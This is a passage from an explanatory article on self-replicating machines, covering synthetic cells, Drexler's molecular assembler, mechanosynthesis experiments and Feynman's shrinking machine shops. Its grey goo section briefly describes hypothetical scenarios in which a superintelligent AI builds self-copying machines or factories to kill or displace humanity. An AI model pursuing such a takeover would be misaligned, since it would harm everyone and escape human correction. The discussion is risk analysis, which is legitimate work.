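Most of these supplies arrive in smaller liposomes, which the team calls feeder cells. SpudCell's membrane protein carries a tag that sticks to nickel on the surface of a feeder. The two membranes then merge, and the feeder's contents enter SpudCell. SpudCell grows by taking in the feeder's lipids and proteins.

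A feeder contains nearly everything in a SpudCell except the genome. A SpudCell still does more than the fuse robot, because it copies 90,000 base pairs from single nucleotides and uses its genes to bring in food. But it can have a gene for a protein without making enough of that protein. Calles concludes that the experimenter has to provide most of the new parts.

Division had held up the field for years. A living cell pulls itself in two with an internal framework of protein fibres, and nobody had built a working one in an artificial cell. Adamala's team instead adds a linking molecule and a bulky protein, streptavidin, to the liquid, and these attach to the protein on SpudCell's surface. As more streptavidin crowds onto the membrane, the molecules push each other apart and bend the membrane until a piece buds off.

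This method works but produces fewer offspring than forcing the cells through a filter with two-micrometre holes. In most multi-generation experiments, the team therefore left the cells with feeders for 12 hours, pushed them through the filter, and repeated this up to five times.

### Five generations

After five rounds, SpudCells are "limping along a little bit", Engelhart told Scientific American (*Did scientists just create synthetic life?*, 2026). Their ribosomes, taken from *E. coli*, deteriorate. Michael Jewett, a bioengineer at Stanford University, suggests that growth and division may also spread the ribosomes too thinly.

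Inheritance is another problem. Only about 30% of the cells still have a full genome after five rounds, and one of the plasmids is present in only half of them. Simple chance can explain a loss of this size. Suppose that a cell has five copies of each plasmid when it divides, and that each copy is equally likely to end up in either half. The chance that a daughter gets no copy of a particular plasmid is 1 in 2⁵, or about 3%. The chance that it gets at least one of all seven is

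(31/32)⁷ ≈ 0.80.

After five divisions, about a third of the cells (0.80⁵) would have a full set. If all the genes were on one piece of DNA, with five copies of that piece, about 85% of the cells would have the whole genome after five divisions. Bacteria do better because they have machinery that moves a copy into each half of the dividing cell.

The team also tested whether a useful gene would spread. It gave some cells a gene variant that makes them produce more of the membrane protein, so they take in more feeders and divide more. After five generations, these cells made up about 60% of the population, or 70% when the team supplied only a tenth as many feeders.

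Adamala does not consider this full Darwinian evolution, because her team introduced the variant. She says in Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026) that the phi29 enzyme copies DNA so accurately that useful mutations hardly ever appear, and she wants a less accurate one. QT45 has the opposite problem of copying too inaccurately. SpudCell's accuracy is an advantage, though, for a replicator meant for manufacturing. Freitas and Merkle consider the ability to evolve undesirable in such a machine, because its owners want it to keep making the same product.

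### What a full cycle still lacks

The largest gap is the ribosome. Adamala told Science News' *No, SpudCells aren’t alive* (2026) that making ribosomes may be the hardest part of building a cell from the bottom up. Calles estimates that ribosomes and transfer RNAs might take another hundred or so genes, about three times as many as SpudCell has now. Jack Szostak, who studies the origin of life at the University of Chicago and supervised Adamala's doctorate, told Quanta Magazine that a system that could make its own ribosomes and other proteins and RNAs would be much closer to a bacterium.

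With more genes, the mixture would also have to make more protein, and it already makes too little. PURE would need to produce about twelve times as much just to double its 36 proteins, not counting ribosomes. Mottaghi and Maerkl suggest improving the recipe and using dialysis, in which small molecules pass through a membrane, to bring in fresh supplies and remove waste.

A complete metabolism matters less at first. The minimal bacterium syn3A depends on a rich medium and still counts as a living cell, so an artificial cell could reasonably do the same and be a replicator with a rich but well-defined feedstock. Ribosomes and finished proteins wouldn't count as feedstock in the same way, because they currently come from living bacteria. As long as SpudCell needs them, each new generation depends on a separate culture of *E. coli*.

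Lipid production, protein renewal and DNA copying also have to work together in one cell. They draw on the same ribosomes and energy, and each has to double its product before the cell divides. If a cell makes slightly too little of an essential part in each generation, its descendants will eventually run out of it. Teams have mostly made progress on these tasks using different mixtures and conditions, so combining their methods will take a lot of adjustment. SpudCell is encouraging because its builders got DNA copying, feeding and division to work in one system.

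Some uses don't require a full cycle of self-copying. Jewett's laboratory makes a water test from cell components that change colour when they detect contamination, and the test has to work only once.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

Dependence on supplies also makes an artificial cell safer. SpudCell stops growing when people stop feeding it, and it has no defences against the outside world. Scientists are more worried about a cell that could live independently and that nothing in nature could control.

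Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known organisms use the same form of amino acids in their ribosome-made proteins and the same form of sugar in their DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024, 38 scientists, including Adamala and several others who work on synthetic cells, warned in *Science* against doing so. Immune systems and natural predators recognize bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium from spreading among people, animals and plants.

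The scientists thought such an organism was at least a decade away. They recommended that no one try to make one or fund the work unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. The warning is unusual because some of its signatories had an interest in the research they wanted to rule out. It also rests on reasoning about how immune systems work, because testing it directly would create the danger.

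Scientists, funders and policymakers have since met to discuss where to set the limits. They have mostly discussed how to prevent mirror organisms without blocking work on individual mirror-image molecules, which can't reproduce and may be useful as medicines. Rules for artificial cells in general face a more basic problem. According to the National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026), researchers have no agreed definition of a synthetic cell and apply the term to many kinds of systems, including very simple membrane bubbles. A rule based on what a cell can do, such as whether it can reproduce without special supplies, would probably work better than one based on the name.

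## Drexler's molecular assembler and the dispute over it

Unlike SpudCell, which needs ribosomes from living bacteria, Eric Drexler's molecular assembler would have no biological parts. It would be a microscopic robot arm that builds objects by pressing reactive molecules together at chosen places, a process called mechanosynthesis. Drexler proposed it in *Engines of Creation* in 1986, and chemists and physicists have argued ever since about whether it could work. Nobody has built an assembler, but since 2025 a Canadian company has carried out some of the individual steps.

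### A billion atoms in a thousand seconds

Drexler started from the ribosome, which makes only one kind of bond. An assembler would switch tools to make several kinds. To copy itself, it would also need a tape of instructions, a reader that turns the tape into arm movements, and machinery for processing chemicals. Drexler didn't claim that an assembler could build everything. Freitas and Merkle point out that *Engines of Creation* uses the phrase "universal assembler" only in a section heading.

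They also describe a fuller version, from a course Drexler taught at Stanford in 1988. It is a tube 200 nanometres wide and 650 nanometres long, about a fiftieth the volume of an *E. coli* cell. Pores at one end let in fuel and raw materials from the surrounding liquid, and the arms work in a vacuum in the middle. Most of the remaining space holds the tape, which describes every part except itself. A separate device copies the tape, like the copier in von Neumann's scheme. Each finished copy plugs the open end of the tube, keeping the liquid out while the arms start on the next one.

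The machine has about a billion atoms, and Drexler assumed that an arm could place a million atoms per second. The copying time is therefore

1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1,000 seconds,

or about 17 minutes, slightly less than *E. coli* takes in rich broth. Two arms sharing the work would need about eight minutes. The division is correct, but it assumes that purified molecules always arrive on time and that the arm places an atom with every movement. A real arm would also have to clear each spot, fetch a loaded tool and put away the used one. With four movements per atom, a copy would take 67 minutes.

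The arm also has to make almost no mistakes. If each placement fails with probability p, the chance that a machine of N atoms has no errors is about e^(−Np). With a billion atoms and a failure rate of one in a billion, 37% of the copies would be perfect. At the rate Drexler gave in 1991, one in a trillion, 99.9% would be perfect.

The plan has to be short, too. Suppose half the atoms belong to the tape and storing one bit takes ten atoms. The tape then holds 50 million bits, or a tenth of a bit for each of the other 500 million atoms. That is enough only if most of the machine repeats a simple pattern, as diamond does.

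### From floating machines to factories

Drexler didn't expect people to manufacture things with floating, tube-shaped replicators. Freitas and Merkle report that he considered them "useful as thought experiments" but thought specialized equipment would be more efficient.

His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes a factory instead. Small organic molecules enter through a mechanism that sorts and orients them, then pass through mills, where moving belts press tools against workpieces. Each station in a mill repeats one operation, so it needs no instructions. The mills make blocks up to a micrometre across, and arms join these into larger blocks. The system has ten stages, each with larger and slower machines than the one before. It would make a one-kilogram object in about an hour. Freitas and Merkle add that a factory of the same mass could copy itself in an hour if it could make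 all its own components.

A factory needs many machines working in parallel because a single arm is hopelessly slow at making anything large. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, calculates that an arm placing a million atoms per second would need more than a billion years to build one gram. In his own design, each of a vast number of "fabricators", which are small programmable assemblers, makes a block 200 nanometres wide. Larger machines join eight blocks into one that is twice as wide, and the factory repeats this 19 times:

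200 nanometres × 2¹⁹ ≈ 10.5 centimetres.

The finished block contains 8¹⁹ of the original blocks, or about 140 million billion.

Phoenix works out a factory's transport, cooling, computer control and protection against radiation damage, and argues that the factory could follow quite soon after the first fabricator. The work makes a reasonable case that scaling up would be ordinary engineering. But the design depends on a working fabricator, which nobody knows how to build.

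Phoenix decided against mills because each station does only one job. Making the parts for a station requires other stations, which have parts of their own, and nobody has worked out how many stations a self-copying set would need, so r in the closure calculation is unknown. A programmable arm keeps r lower, because a new part may need only new instructions, but it works more slowly than a mill.

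### Making one bond

Chemists usually mix molecules and let them collide at random. In mechanosynthesis, a machine brings one reactive molecule to one chosen spot. In the designs for building with diamond, hydrogen atoms cover the surface so that it doesn't react with everything it touches. One cycle goes roughly like this:

1. A tool that binds hydrogen strongly touches the surface and pulls off hydrogen atoms, exposing reactive carbon.
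2. The arm brings up a second tool, which has a pair of carbon atoms at its tip, and presses until the pair bonds to the exposed spot.
3. The arm pulls back. The pair is now bonded to both the tool and the surface, so one side has to give way. If the tool's bonds break first, the pair stays on the surface.
4. The arm exchanges the empty tool for a loaded one. Other reactions put a new carbon pair on the empty tool and remove the hydrogen from the first tool.

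Phoenix cites a set of reactions that Ralph Merkle worked out on paper for the last step. The third step attracted more attention because a tool this small has no grip it can open. In one early simulation, a tool that held the carbon pair on germanium atoms failed to release the pair four times out of five. Later results were better. According to Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*, a team that included Freitas and Merkle used more than 100,000 hours of processor time to simulate the germanium tool. The simulated tool placed its carbon on diamond at both room temperature and 80 K (−193 °C).

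### Carbon on silicon

Real diamond was much harder to work with. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had criticized the designs, agreed to test the idea in his laboratory. After ten months his team had only a few blurred images of a diamond surface. Good diamond surfaces take a lot of preparation, and a microscope tip that loses its shape on diamond is slow to repair. The team switched to silicon because it becomes flat when heated to about 1,200 °C.

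Work on building with carbon continued at a private company, Nanofactory Corporation. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017, and it became CBN Nano Technologies, according to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote recent papers from the company.

Researchers can move single atoms with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which brings a fine point close to a surface and maps the surface by measuring a tiny current across the gap. In 1990 researchers at IBM used one to spell out the company's name in xenon atoms. Those atoms only rested on the metal beneath them, and making chemical bonds reliably takes more control. Researchers usually don't know exactly which atoms are at the end of the point.

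Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, avoided this problem by reversing the arrangement. Their moving probe ends in a flat patch of silicon tens of nanometres across, and tall tool molecules stand on the surface opposite. Each molecule acts as a fine point that images the probe, and the researchers build on the probe. They first used the method to remove single hydrogen atoms mechanically, with no voltage.

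Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, then used it to add carbon. They worked in a vacuum at 4 K, four degrees above absolute zero, on silicon covered with hydrogen. Placing one pair of carbon atoms takes six steps:

1. The researchers choose an upright tool molecule and use it to image the building site.
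2. Voltage pulses knock two hydrogen atoms off the site, exposing two reactive silicon atoms.
3. A higher voltage, applied away from the site, removes the iodine atom that caps the tool. This exposes a reactive pair of carbon atoms.
4. With the voltage at zero, the probe approaches the tool and retreats, going 50 picometres deeper each time. That is less than half the length of the carbon pair.
5. Once the carbon bonds to the silicon, pulling back breaks its bond to the tool. The pair then tips over and bonds to the second silicon atom.
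6. The researchers move to an unused tool molecule and use it to inspect the result.

Cowie and colleagues placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X. They also added new pairs to ones already on the surface, making chains of four atoms.

In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same tool on bare silicon. It left its carbon on the surface in only 107 of 197 attempts, and it often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then redesigned the tool to remove silicon. They replaced its germanium atom with carbon to strengthen its hold on the carbon pair, and they shortened the legs that attach it to the surface. The new tool removed silicon every time, at both 4 K and 77 K (−196 °C).

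| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Place a carbon pair on prepared silicon | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside the first | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% |

Multiplying the four carbon rates gives a 70% chance of building the two chains, eight atoms in all, without a mistake. Even 163 successes in a row are consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 2%, whereas a machine with a billion atoms needs a rate of about one in a trillion. Inspection can compensate for some failures. When one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, Blue and colleagues saw and removed it.

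The team has put carbon on silicon but hasn't yet built diamond. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) describes tools that carry one carbon atom and two hydrogens, nearly the smallest useful piece for building with carbon. Everyone who wrote the 2026 papers works or has worked for the company, which has filed patents on the method, so replication by another laboratory would be valuable.

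### "Fat fingers" and "sticky fingers"

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996, argued that chemistry rules out assemblers. His exchange with Drexler in 2003 became the best-known part of the dispute. A reaction involves several atoms at once, so Smalley thought an assembler would need several fingers to control them, and the fingers would be too fat to fit in the space available. He also thought the fingers would be too sticky, because an atom bonded to one might not come off.

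Drexler replied that his design has no such fingers. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* recounts that he proposed to position a reactive group already bonded to a tool, and to rely on the shape of the tool and the strength of the bonds to control the other atoms. He also pointed to enzymes and ribosomes, which work without fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, which limits what they can make.

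The Canadian experiments support Drexler's main point that a single tool molecule, working in a vacuum without enzymes or water, can carry carbon to a chosen spot and leave it there. The 54% success rate on bare silicon shows that stickiness is a real effect, but careful preparation of the surface raised the rate to 93%. Biostasis concludes that fat and sticky fingers are design problems rather than fundamental barriers in these limited systems, which seems fair.

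The fat-finger problem remains in a milder form. In 9 of the 351 carbon experiments, the tool took a hydrogen atom from a neighbouring site instead of bonding where it should. These experiments used an open, flat surface, which is the easiest place to reach, whereas a tool working inside a half-built gear would have reactive atoms on several sides.

Smalley objected to the principle of positional chemistry. Most other objections concern Drexler's particular machines or the difficulty of building the first one.

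### Heat, surfaces and water

The British physicist Richard Jones argued in *Soft Machines* (2004) that nanomachines should work like cells, whose flexible parts make use of random thermal motion. Drexler's rigid arm has to resist that motion. How far its tip strays depends on its stiffness:

typical error = √(thermal energy ÷ stiffness).

At room temperature the thermal energy is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, enough to make an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre typically stray by 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. Neighbouring atoms on a diamond surface are about 0.25 nanometres apart. If a placement fails when the tip strays sideways by half that distance, about one attempt in a billion will fail. Doubling the stiffness cuts the failure rate to a few in a billion billion. An arm a hundred times as flexible as the first would stray by 0.2 nanometres,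 too far to target one atom reliably.

Drexler made his arm thick and stubby for this reason, and he calculated that its error rate might be as low as one in 10¹⁵. Heat therefore rules out floppy arms but not stiff ones. The experiments haven't tested this at room temperature, where thermal errors are about nine times as large as at 4 K.

Jones also doubted that tiny diamond parts would keep their shape. Atoms at a surface have no neighbours on one side, so they tend to rearrange, and a large share of the atoms in a very small gear are at its surface. Covering the surface with hydrogen helps a lot. The Canadian results show both effects. When Blue and colleagues removed two neighbouring atoms from bare silicon, the surrounding atoms formed a new pair across the gap, even at 4 K. On hydrogen-covered silicon, the carbon pairs remained unchanged for days to weeks. Designers would have to check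 each part, and some of the gears and bearings drawn in the 1990s may not keep their shape.

Water is a bigger problem for the floating tube. A stray molecule of water or oxygen can ruin a reactive tool, so the machine would have to take in raw materials and expel waste without breaking its vacuum. A machine that ran on natural materials would also have to make its own fuel and building blocks from them. The best-known catalysts for such selective chemistry are enzymes, which have to flex to work and usually need water. A machine with enough enzymes to do all this would be close to a living cell, and the rigid arms would add little.

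These objections are strong against a free-living diamond machine but much weaker against a sealed factory that gets purified chemicals from an ordinary chemical plant and power from a cable.

Critics also ask how a machine with a diamond shell could divide, since carbon atoms are very hard to remove from diamond. The tube doesn't have to divide, because it builds each copy inside and pushes it out of the open end.

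### Ready-made atoms and loaded tools

Drexler's remark that atoms come ready-made is right as far as the elements are concerned. Freitas and Merkle designed an assembler that uses only four elements, compared with the 18 that NASA's lunar factory needed. All of the assembler's roughly 204 million atoms are carbon or hydrogen, except for 30 silicon and 30 tin atoms.

But the carbon atoms must first be attached to tools. In the Canadian experiments, chemists do this in advance by synthesizing tool molecules. Each one has about 50 atoms and delivers two of them, and the researchers use a fresh one every time. An assembler that worked this way would waste 48 atoms for every two it placed, so it would have to reload its tools instead. The reloading equipment would be another part of the machine to copy.

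The feedstock also has to be pure. If a machine with a billion atoms gets its carbon from acetylene, a gas with two carbon atoms per molecule, it has to take in about 500 million molecules. At a purity of 99.9999%, about 500 of them would be something else. Three stages of sorting, each letting through one impurity in a thousand, would reduce the impurities from one molecule in a million to one in 10¹⁵. Repeated sorting takes energy and equipment, as proofreading does in cells, but that seems a smaller problem than making and reloading the tools.

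A designer could avoid most of these difficulties by supplying larger pieces. Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* compares two versions of a nanofactory that make the same range of products. One starts from acetylene and first builds small blocks called nanoblocks. The other receives cassettes of finished nanoblocks and only joins them together, which might be 10% of the work. A designer could fairly easily make the second factory entirely out of nanoblocks, and it could then copy itself. The first does more but can't copy itself, because its block-making machinery can make only blocks. It might need 100 times as much equipment to build that machinery too.

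The 10% and the 100 are guesses, but the comparison is sound. The second factory is the molecular version of the robot that stacks ready-made cubes.

### Speed against self-copying

Nick Szabo made a related objection in *Nanotechnology, Self-Reproduction & Agile Manufacturing* (1994), which was that Drexler had estimated the copying time from the number of atoms and the speed of the arm without designing a machine that could carry out every operation in a full cycle. One awkward part, such as a ratchet inside the arm, might require a more complicated arm or extra machinery to deliver its molecules, so supplying the last 1% could create more gaps than it closed.

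Szabo suspected a trade-off between generality and speed. Bacteria copy themselves quickly but depend on other organisms for food, while lichens are more self-sufficient and grow slowly. He expected something similar at the molecular scale, where very fast machines would make one class of product but couldn't make themselves. He even thought there might be no way to arrange, say, 10 million carbon atoms into a machine that can copy itself.

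The lichen analogy is loose because lichens also grow slowly for lack of water and nutrients. But the mills in *Nanosystems* fit the argument well. They are fast because each station does one thing, and Phoenix rejected them for the same reason. Szabo's doubt about small diamond replicators is harder to judge. Cells are small replicators, but they use a much wider range of chemistry than diamond machines would. A larger machine, or one that gets difficult parts from outside, would have a better chance.

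Szabo was more optimistic about design. He expected computers to search for workable sets of operations that no human team could find. He also noted that early life developed a way to reproduce, so there may be many solutions, but neither point shows that a replicator made of diamond is one of them.

### Building the first one

The first assembler would have no other assembler to build it. Drexler's proposed arm has 49 parts and about 4 million atoms, not counting its base and controls. The Canadian method needs several microscope images for each placement, and each image usually takes a minute or more. If placing each carbon pair took ten minutes, one microscope working continuously would take about 38 years to place 4 million atoms. At a failure rate of 7%, it would also have to correct about 140,000 mistakes. At the same rate of placement, a full billion-atom machine would take about 9,500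 years.

Better automation would help. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. Such a system could work around the clock and might learn to take fewer images. But a large speed-up would also require many probes working at once, and researchers would have to develop the operations for building a complete three-dimensional part.

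Experience so far suggests that calculation won't replace experiments soon. The diamond tools looked promising in simulations, but the Nottingham team never got far enough to try one. In the later work on silicon, the calculated strengths of the tool's bond and the surface's bond differed by only about 1%, too little to predict with confidence which would break. In experiments on a prepared surface, the tool's bond nearly always broke. AI may improve such calculations a great deal, but researchers will still need experiments to find the errors in them.

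Researchers have now mechanically placed a pair of carbon atoms at a chosen site, which sceptics could long say nobody had done. The sceptics' more general criticism still holds, because each new surface, tool and reaction tends to bring problems that the designs on paper left out.

### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that replicators might escape and consume the living world, a scenario known as "grey goo". The fear comes from exponential growth. A machine of a billion carbon atoms weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms. If one such machine began copying itself and the population doubled every 1,000 seconds, the population would outweigh the Earth after 138 doublings, or about 38 hours.

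By the same arithmetic, *E. coli* would outweigh the Earth in about 44 hours, but it runs out of food first. A floating assembler that needed special chemicals would also stop when those chemicals ran out. Grey goo would have to live on natural materials, find its own energy and survive outdoors, and the objections about water and enzymes apply fully to it.

In 2004 Drexler and Phoenix argued that manufacturers would have no reason to build a free-living replicator. A nanofactory doesn't need to move about or use natural resources, and people can expand production without one that does. They recommended banning anything resembling a dangerous replicator, but considered new weapons a more serious risk. This was mainly a change of emphasis, since Drexler had already preferred specialized factories in 1991.

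The Foresight Institute comparison similarly concludes that self-replication is "essentially worthless" as a measure of risk. It argues that a government that wanted to master nanotechnology would learn far more from the acetylene factory, which can't copy itself, than from the block-joining factory, which can. The conclusion goes too far, because although self-replication is a poor measure of risk for machines that depend on purchased cassettes, it would be the main concern with a machine that needed only air and sunlight.

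Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, described a machine of that kind in a 2022 essay. In his scenario, a superintelligent AI designs "diamondoid bacteria" that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. This is the most demanding version of Drexler's idea, because the machines would have to work without special feedstock, a sealed factory or a supplied source of power.

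*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that the danger from AI doesn't depend on molecular assemblers. An AI could replace human industry with self-copying robot factories like Feynman's Autofac, or with a combination of engineered organisms and ordinary machines. One commenter agreed that robot factories would work, but thought the difference mattered because people would notice them and might then get two or three chances to correct an AI only slightly more capable than humans. The commenter was also glad that Yudkowsky's 2025 book no longer treats exotic nanotechnology as a primary threat.

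The essay also defends Drexler's idea itself, arguing that there are so many possible designs that proving them all impossible would be very hard. That is true, but it doesn't show how long even a very capable AI would need to find a working design and build the first machine.

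## Attempts to bridge the two scales

A full-size microscope places atoms far too slowly to build the first assembler. In a December 1959 talk, published as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), the physicist Richard Feynman suggested a way to make tiny tools using large ones. A machine shop would build a smaller machine shop, which would build a smaller one still.

### Shops that build smaller shops

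Feynman started from the remote-controlled hands that workers in nuclear plants used to handle radioactive material. An operator moves levers, and motors make mechanical hands repeat the movements. Feynman wanted to build hands a quarter of the usual size and use them to make a quarter-size lathe and other tools. These tools would make hands a sixteenth of the usual size, which the operator would connect to the original levers.

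Going from a one-metre machine to a one-micrometre machine is a millionfold reduction. At a factor of four per step, it takes

log 1,000,000 ÷ log 4 ≈ 9.97,

or ten steps. Two more would reach about 60 nanometres, roughly the size of the arm that Drexler later designed.

A single tiny lathe can't make much, so Feynman proposed that each set of hands make ten sets at the next smaller size. Ten steps would produce ten billion sets. They would need hardly any material, because a billion lathes at 1/4,000 scale contain less than 2% of the metal in one ordinary lathe.

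The operator would control all the hands with the same levers, so they would make the same movements at the same time. The small shops therefore wouldn't have to make computers. But a shop with a broken drill would get the same commands as the others, and the operator might never notice the fault.

The cutting might not take long. If the first shop needed a year to build the next one, and each later shop worked four times as fast as its parent, all ten steps would take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or about 1.3 years. Restoring precision at every step would probably take much longer. Ten micrometres of play in a hinge is harmless in a one-metre machine, but it is 1% of the length of a one-millimetre machine.

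The operator would therefore have to stop at each size and make the new tools more accurate. Feynman suggested grinding the lathe's long screw against nuts that can be taken apart and reversed, and flattening three surfaces by rubbing them together in pairs, as machinists do at full size. He called the whole plan "a very long and very difficult program".

### Hall's workcell

In the Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 3)*, J. Storrs Hall blames a "giggle factor" for the fact that nobody had tried Feynman's path. People are used to factories that are much bigger and more complicated than their products, so a compact machine that copies itself sounds absurd to them.

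Such a machine is also awkward to design. Engineers normally know what a factory has to make before they design it, but here the product is the factory itself. Hall therefore compares designing it to solving a set of equations by repeated approximation.

Hall thought most earlier designers had gone to one of two extremes. Some supplied complicated modules, which left the machine little to do. Others, like the NASA team, started from natural raw materials and ended up with an enormous system. Hall's compromise is a workcell with a 3D printer, a milling machine to finish the printed surfaces, and a pair of remote-controlled arms. Engineers would find out how much of itself the workcell could make, then improve the design and try again. Hall estimated that RepRap was about a quarter of a self-copying machine, because it made about half its parts and making parts is about half the work.

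The workcell would then build smaller versions of itself. Foresight Institute's *Scaling KSRM Design Considerations* (KSRM means "kinematic self-replicating machine") points out that this avoids a common problem with 3D printers, which usually can't print anything as large as themselves. The problem returns at the end, because the smallest workcells have to make copies of their own size to multiply. Hall expected to start at about a thousandth of normal size, which would skip the first five of the ten steps.

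Engineers can already make small machines without going through those steps. Feynman offered $1,000 for an electric motor that would fit in a cube 0.4 millimetres across, and Freitas and Merkle recount that William McLellan won the prize within a year. His motor had 13 parts. In 1994 the Japanese company Nippondenso made a working electric car 4.8 millimetres long. People assembled its 24 parts with a tool designed for handling living cells, and each car cost more than a full-size luxury model. These machines show that tiny parts can work together, but they are not evidence that a tiny shop could make them.

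### What goes wrong on the way down

Some things get easier as machines shrink. A part's weight falls faster than its strength, so small parts hardly bend under their own weight. But several other effects would require redesigning the machine, not just shrinking it.

Small parts stick together. A nut at a thousandth of normal size has a billionth of the weight but a millionth of the surface area. If the attraction between surfaces is proportional to their area, it becomes a thousand times stronger relative to weight. Feynman predicted that a nut unscrewed from its bolt wouldn't fall off, and that the hands would have trouble putting things down. This stickiness is a larger-scale version of Smalley's "sticky fingers".

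Oil also behaves as if it were thicker at small scales. Feynman thought small bearings could run dry, because heat would escape before they became too hot. Nippondenso's car seized up when given a tenth of a microgram of lubricant, which supports his point about oil. When the car ran dry, though, its moving parts were visibly worn after about half an hour. A better-designed silicon motor at the University of Utah ran for more than 300 million revolutions with very little wear.

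Most ordinary motors use magnetism, which becomes weaker on a small scale. If the current through each square millimetre of wire stays the same, shrinking a motor's dimensions to a quarter cuts the force between its coils to 1/256. The force between electrically charged plates falls only to 1/16 if the electric field stays the same. Permanent magnets also change with size, because a large one contains many separately magnetized regions and a tiny one may have room for only one. Hall therefore expected to use electrostatic motors, in which electric charges pull the rotor round in small steps. By 1990 researchers had made some with rotors 100 micrometres across. They turned about 250 times a second and lasted about a million revolutions, or little more than an hour.

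Heat causes trouble for other tools. A part at a thousandth of normal size cools about a million times as fast, so a petrol engine would lose its heat before the fuel could explode. A printer that melts its material can better control when the material sets if it cools fast, but heat also spreads quickly across a tiny part, which makes melting only one spot harder. For the smaller workcells, Hall suggested depositing metal with an electric current, as in electroplating.

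Metal parts become less uniform as they shrink. Metal consists of small crystals, or grains, often tens of micrometres across. A large steel shaft contains so many that their differences average out, but a shaft 10 micrometres thick may be only one grain wide in places. Feynman preferred glass and plastic, which have no grains.

The most serious change is in tolerances. Feynman considered a car whose parts have to be accurate to about 10 micrometres. At 1/4,000 of the size, the car is a millimetre long and the permitted error is 2.5 nanometres, or about ten atoms. Scaling down reaches this size after only six of the ten steps. Hall similarly notes that tolerances reach the size of atoms when the parts are little more than halfway down to molecular size. For a one-micrometre part to be accurate to one part in 10,000, its errors would have to be smaller than an atom. No round shaft can meet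 that standard, because its surface is a series of steps one atom high. Grinding can't remove these steps, since each scratch removes many atoms.

Precision becomes easier again near the atomic scale. Feynman pointed out that a machine 100 atoms high has to be correct only to within half of one per cent. Its height must be a whole number of atoms, so any smaller error disappears. Intermediate sizes are probably the hardest to build. A one-micrometre cube of metal is too small to machine accurately, but it contains tens of billions of atoms, far too many to place one by one with today's microscopes.

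The Canadian experiments in mechanosynthesis show that atoms can be manipulated without shrinking a machine shop, but the experiments lack small, fast tools. In 1996 Freitas conjectured that a replicator works best when it is supplied with parts about the same size as its own. A robot made from one-centimetre parts, for example, has to assemble smaller inputs into one-centimetre parts and cut up larger ones. If Freitas is right, an efficient replicator that starts from molecules must itself have molecular parts.

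### Copying time and mass

Small machines should also copy themselves faster, because their tools have less far to move. Freitas and Merkle compared copying time with mass for 126 species and nine artificial replicators, some of them only proposals. The masses span nearly 20 powers of ten. Their trend line is

copying time in seconds = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4),

where M is the mass in kilograms. A replicator 10,000 times as heavy therefore takes ten times as long. The table compares this formula with some of the replicators described so far and two others that Freitas and Merkle included. One is the auxon, a small machine that Lackner and Wendt proposed, and the other is a self-copying space probe that Freitas proposed.

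| Replicator | Mass | Time on the trend line | Actual or proposed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | about 10⁻¹⁵ kg | 53 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Cornell robot (four cubes) | 2.5 kg | 8.5 months | 2.5 minutes |
| Auxon | 20 kg | 14 months | 4.6 months |
| Autofac | 50 kg | 18 months | 5 weeks |
| NASA's lunar seed | 100 tonnes | 10 years | 1 year |
| Freitas's space probe | 443 tonnes | 15 years | 54 years |

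Freitas and Merkle describe the lunar factory, the probe and the auxon as close to the line. The chart covers such a wide range that a tenfold difference looks small, but that difference matters a great deal to anyone planning a factory. Most of the machines' replication times are assumptions, including the lunar seed's one year.

The biological data are less uniform than a single line suggests, because Freitas and Merkle had to measure copying time in several ways. They used the time between divisions for bacteria, the time to first flowering for trees, and the length of pregnancy for mammals. For a 70 kg person, the line gives about 20 months, which is longer than the nine months of pregnancy but much shorter than the nearly twenty years it takes to grow a new adult.

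A trend in organisms need not apply to machines. One explanation for the quarter power is that blood vessels and similar branching networks limit how quickly a large body can distribute food and energy, but factories can distribute materials differently. Freitas and Merkle report Hall's analysis of a nanofactory in which every stage is a scaled-up version of the one before. Doubling its length, width and height makes it eight times as heavy but only four times as productive, so it takes twice as long to make its own mass. A factory 1,000 times as heavy would take 10 times as long, compared with 5.6 times for an organism. Hall also found a branching layout that would scale as organisms do, but he didn't know whether working machinery could fit into it.

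Feedstock matters too. The Cornell robot is about 150,000 times faster than the trend because it stacks finished cubes, while an organism of the same mass has to grow all its own tissue. Another paper by Hall, *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, uses a model with no mass in it at all:

copying time = assembly operations per copy ÷ (number of arms × operations per second for each arm).

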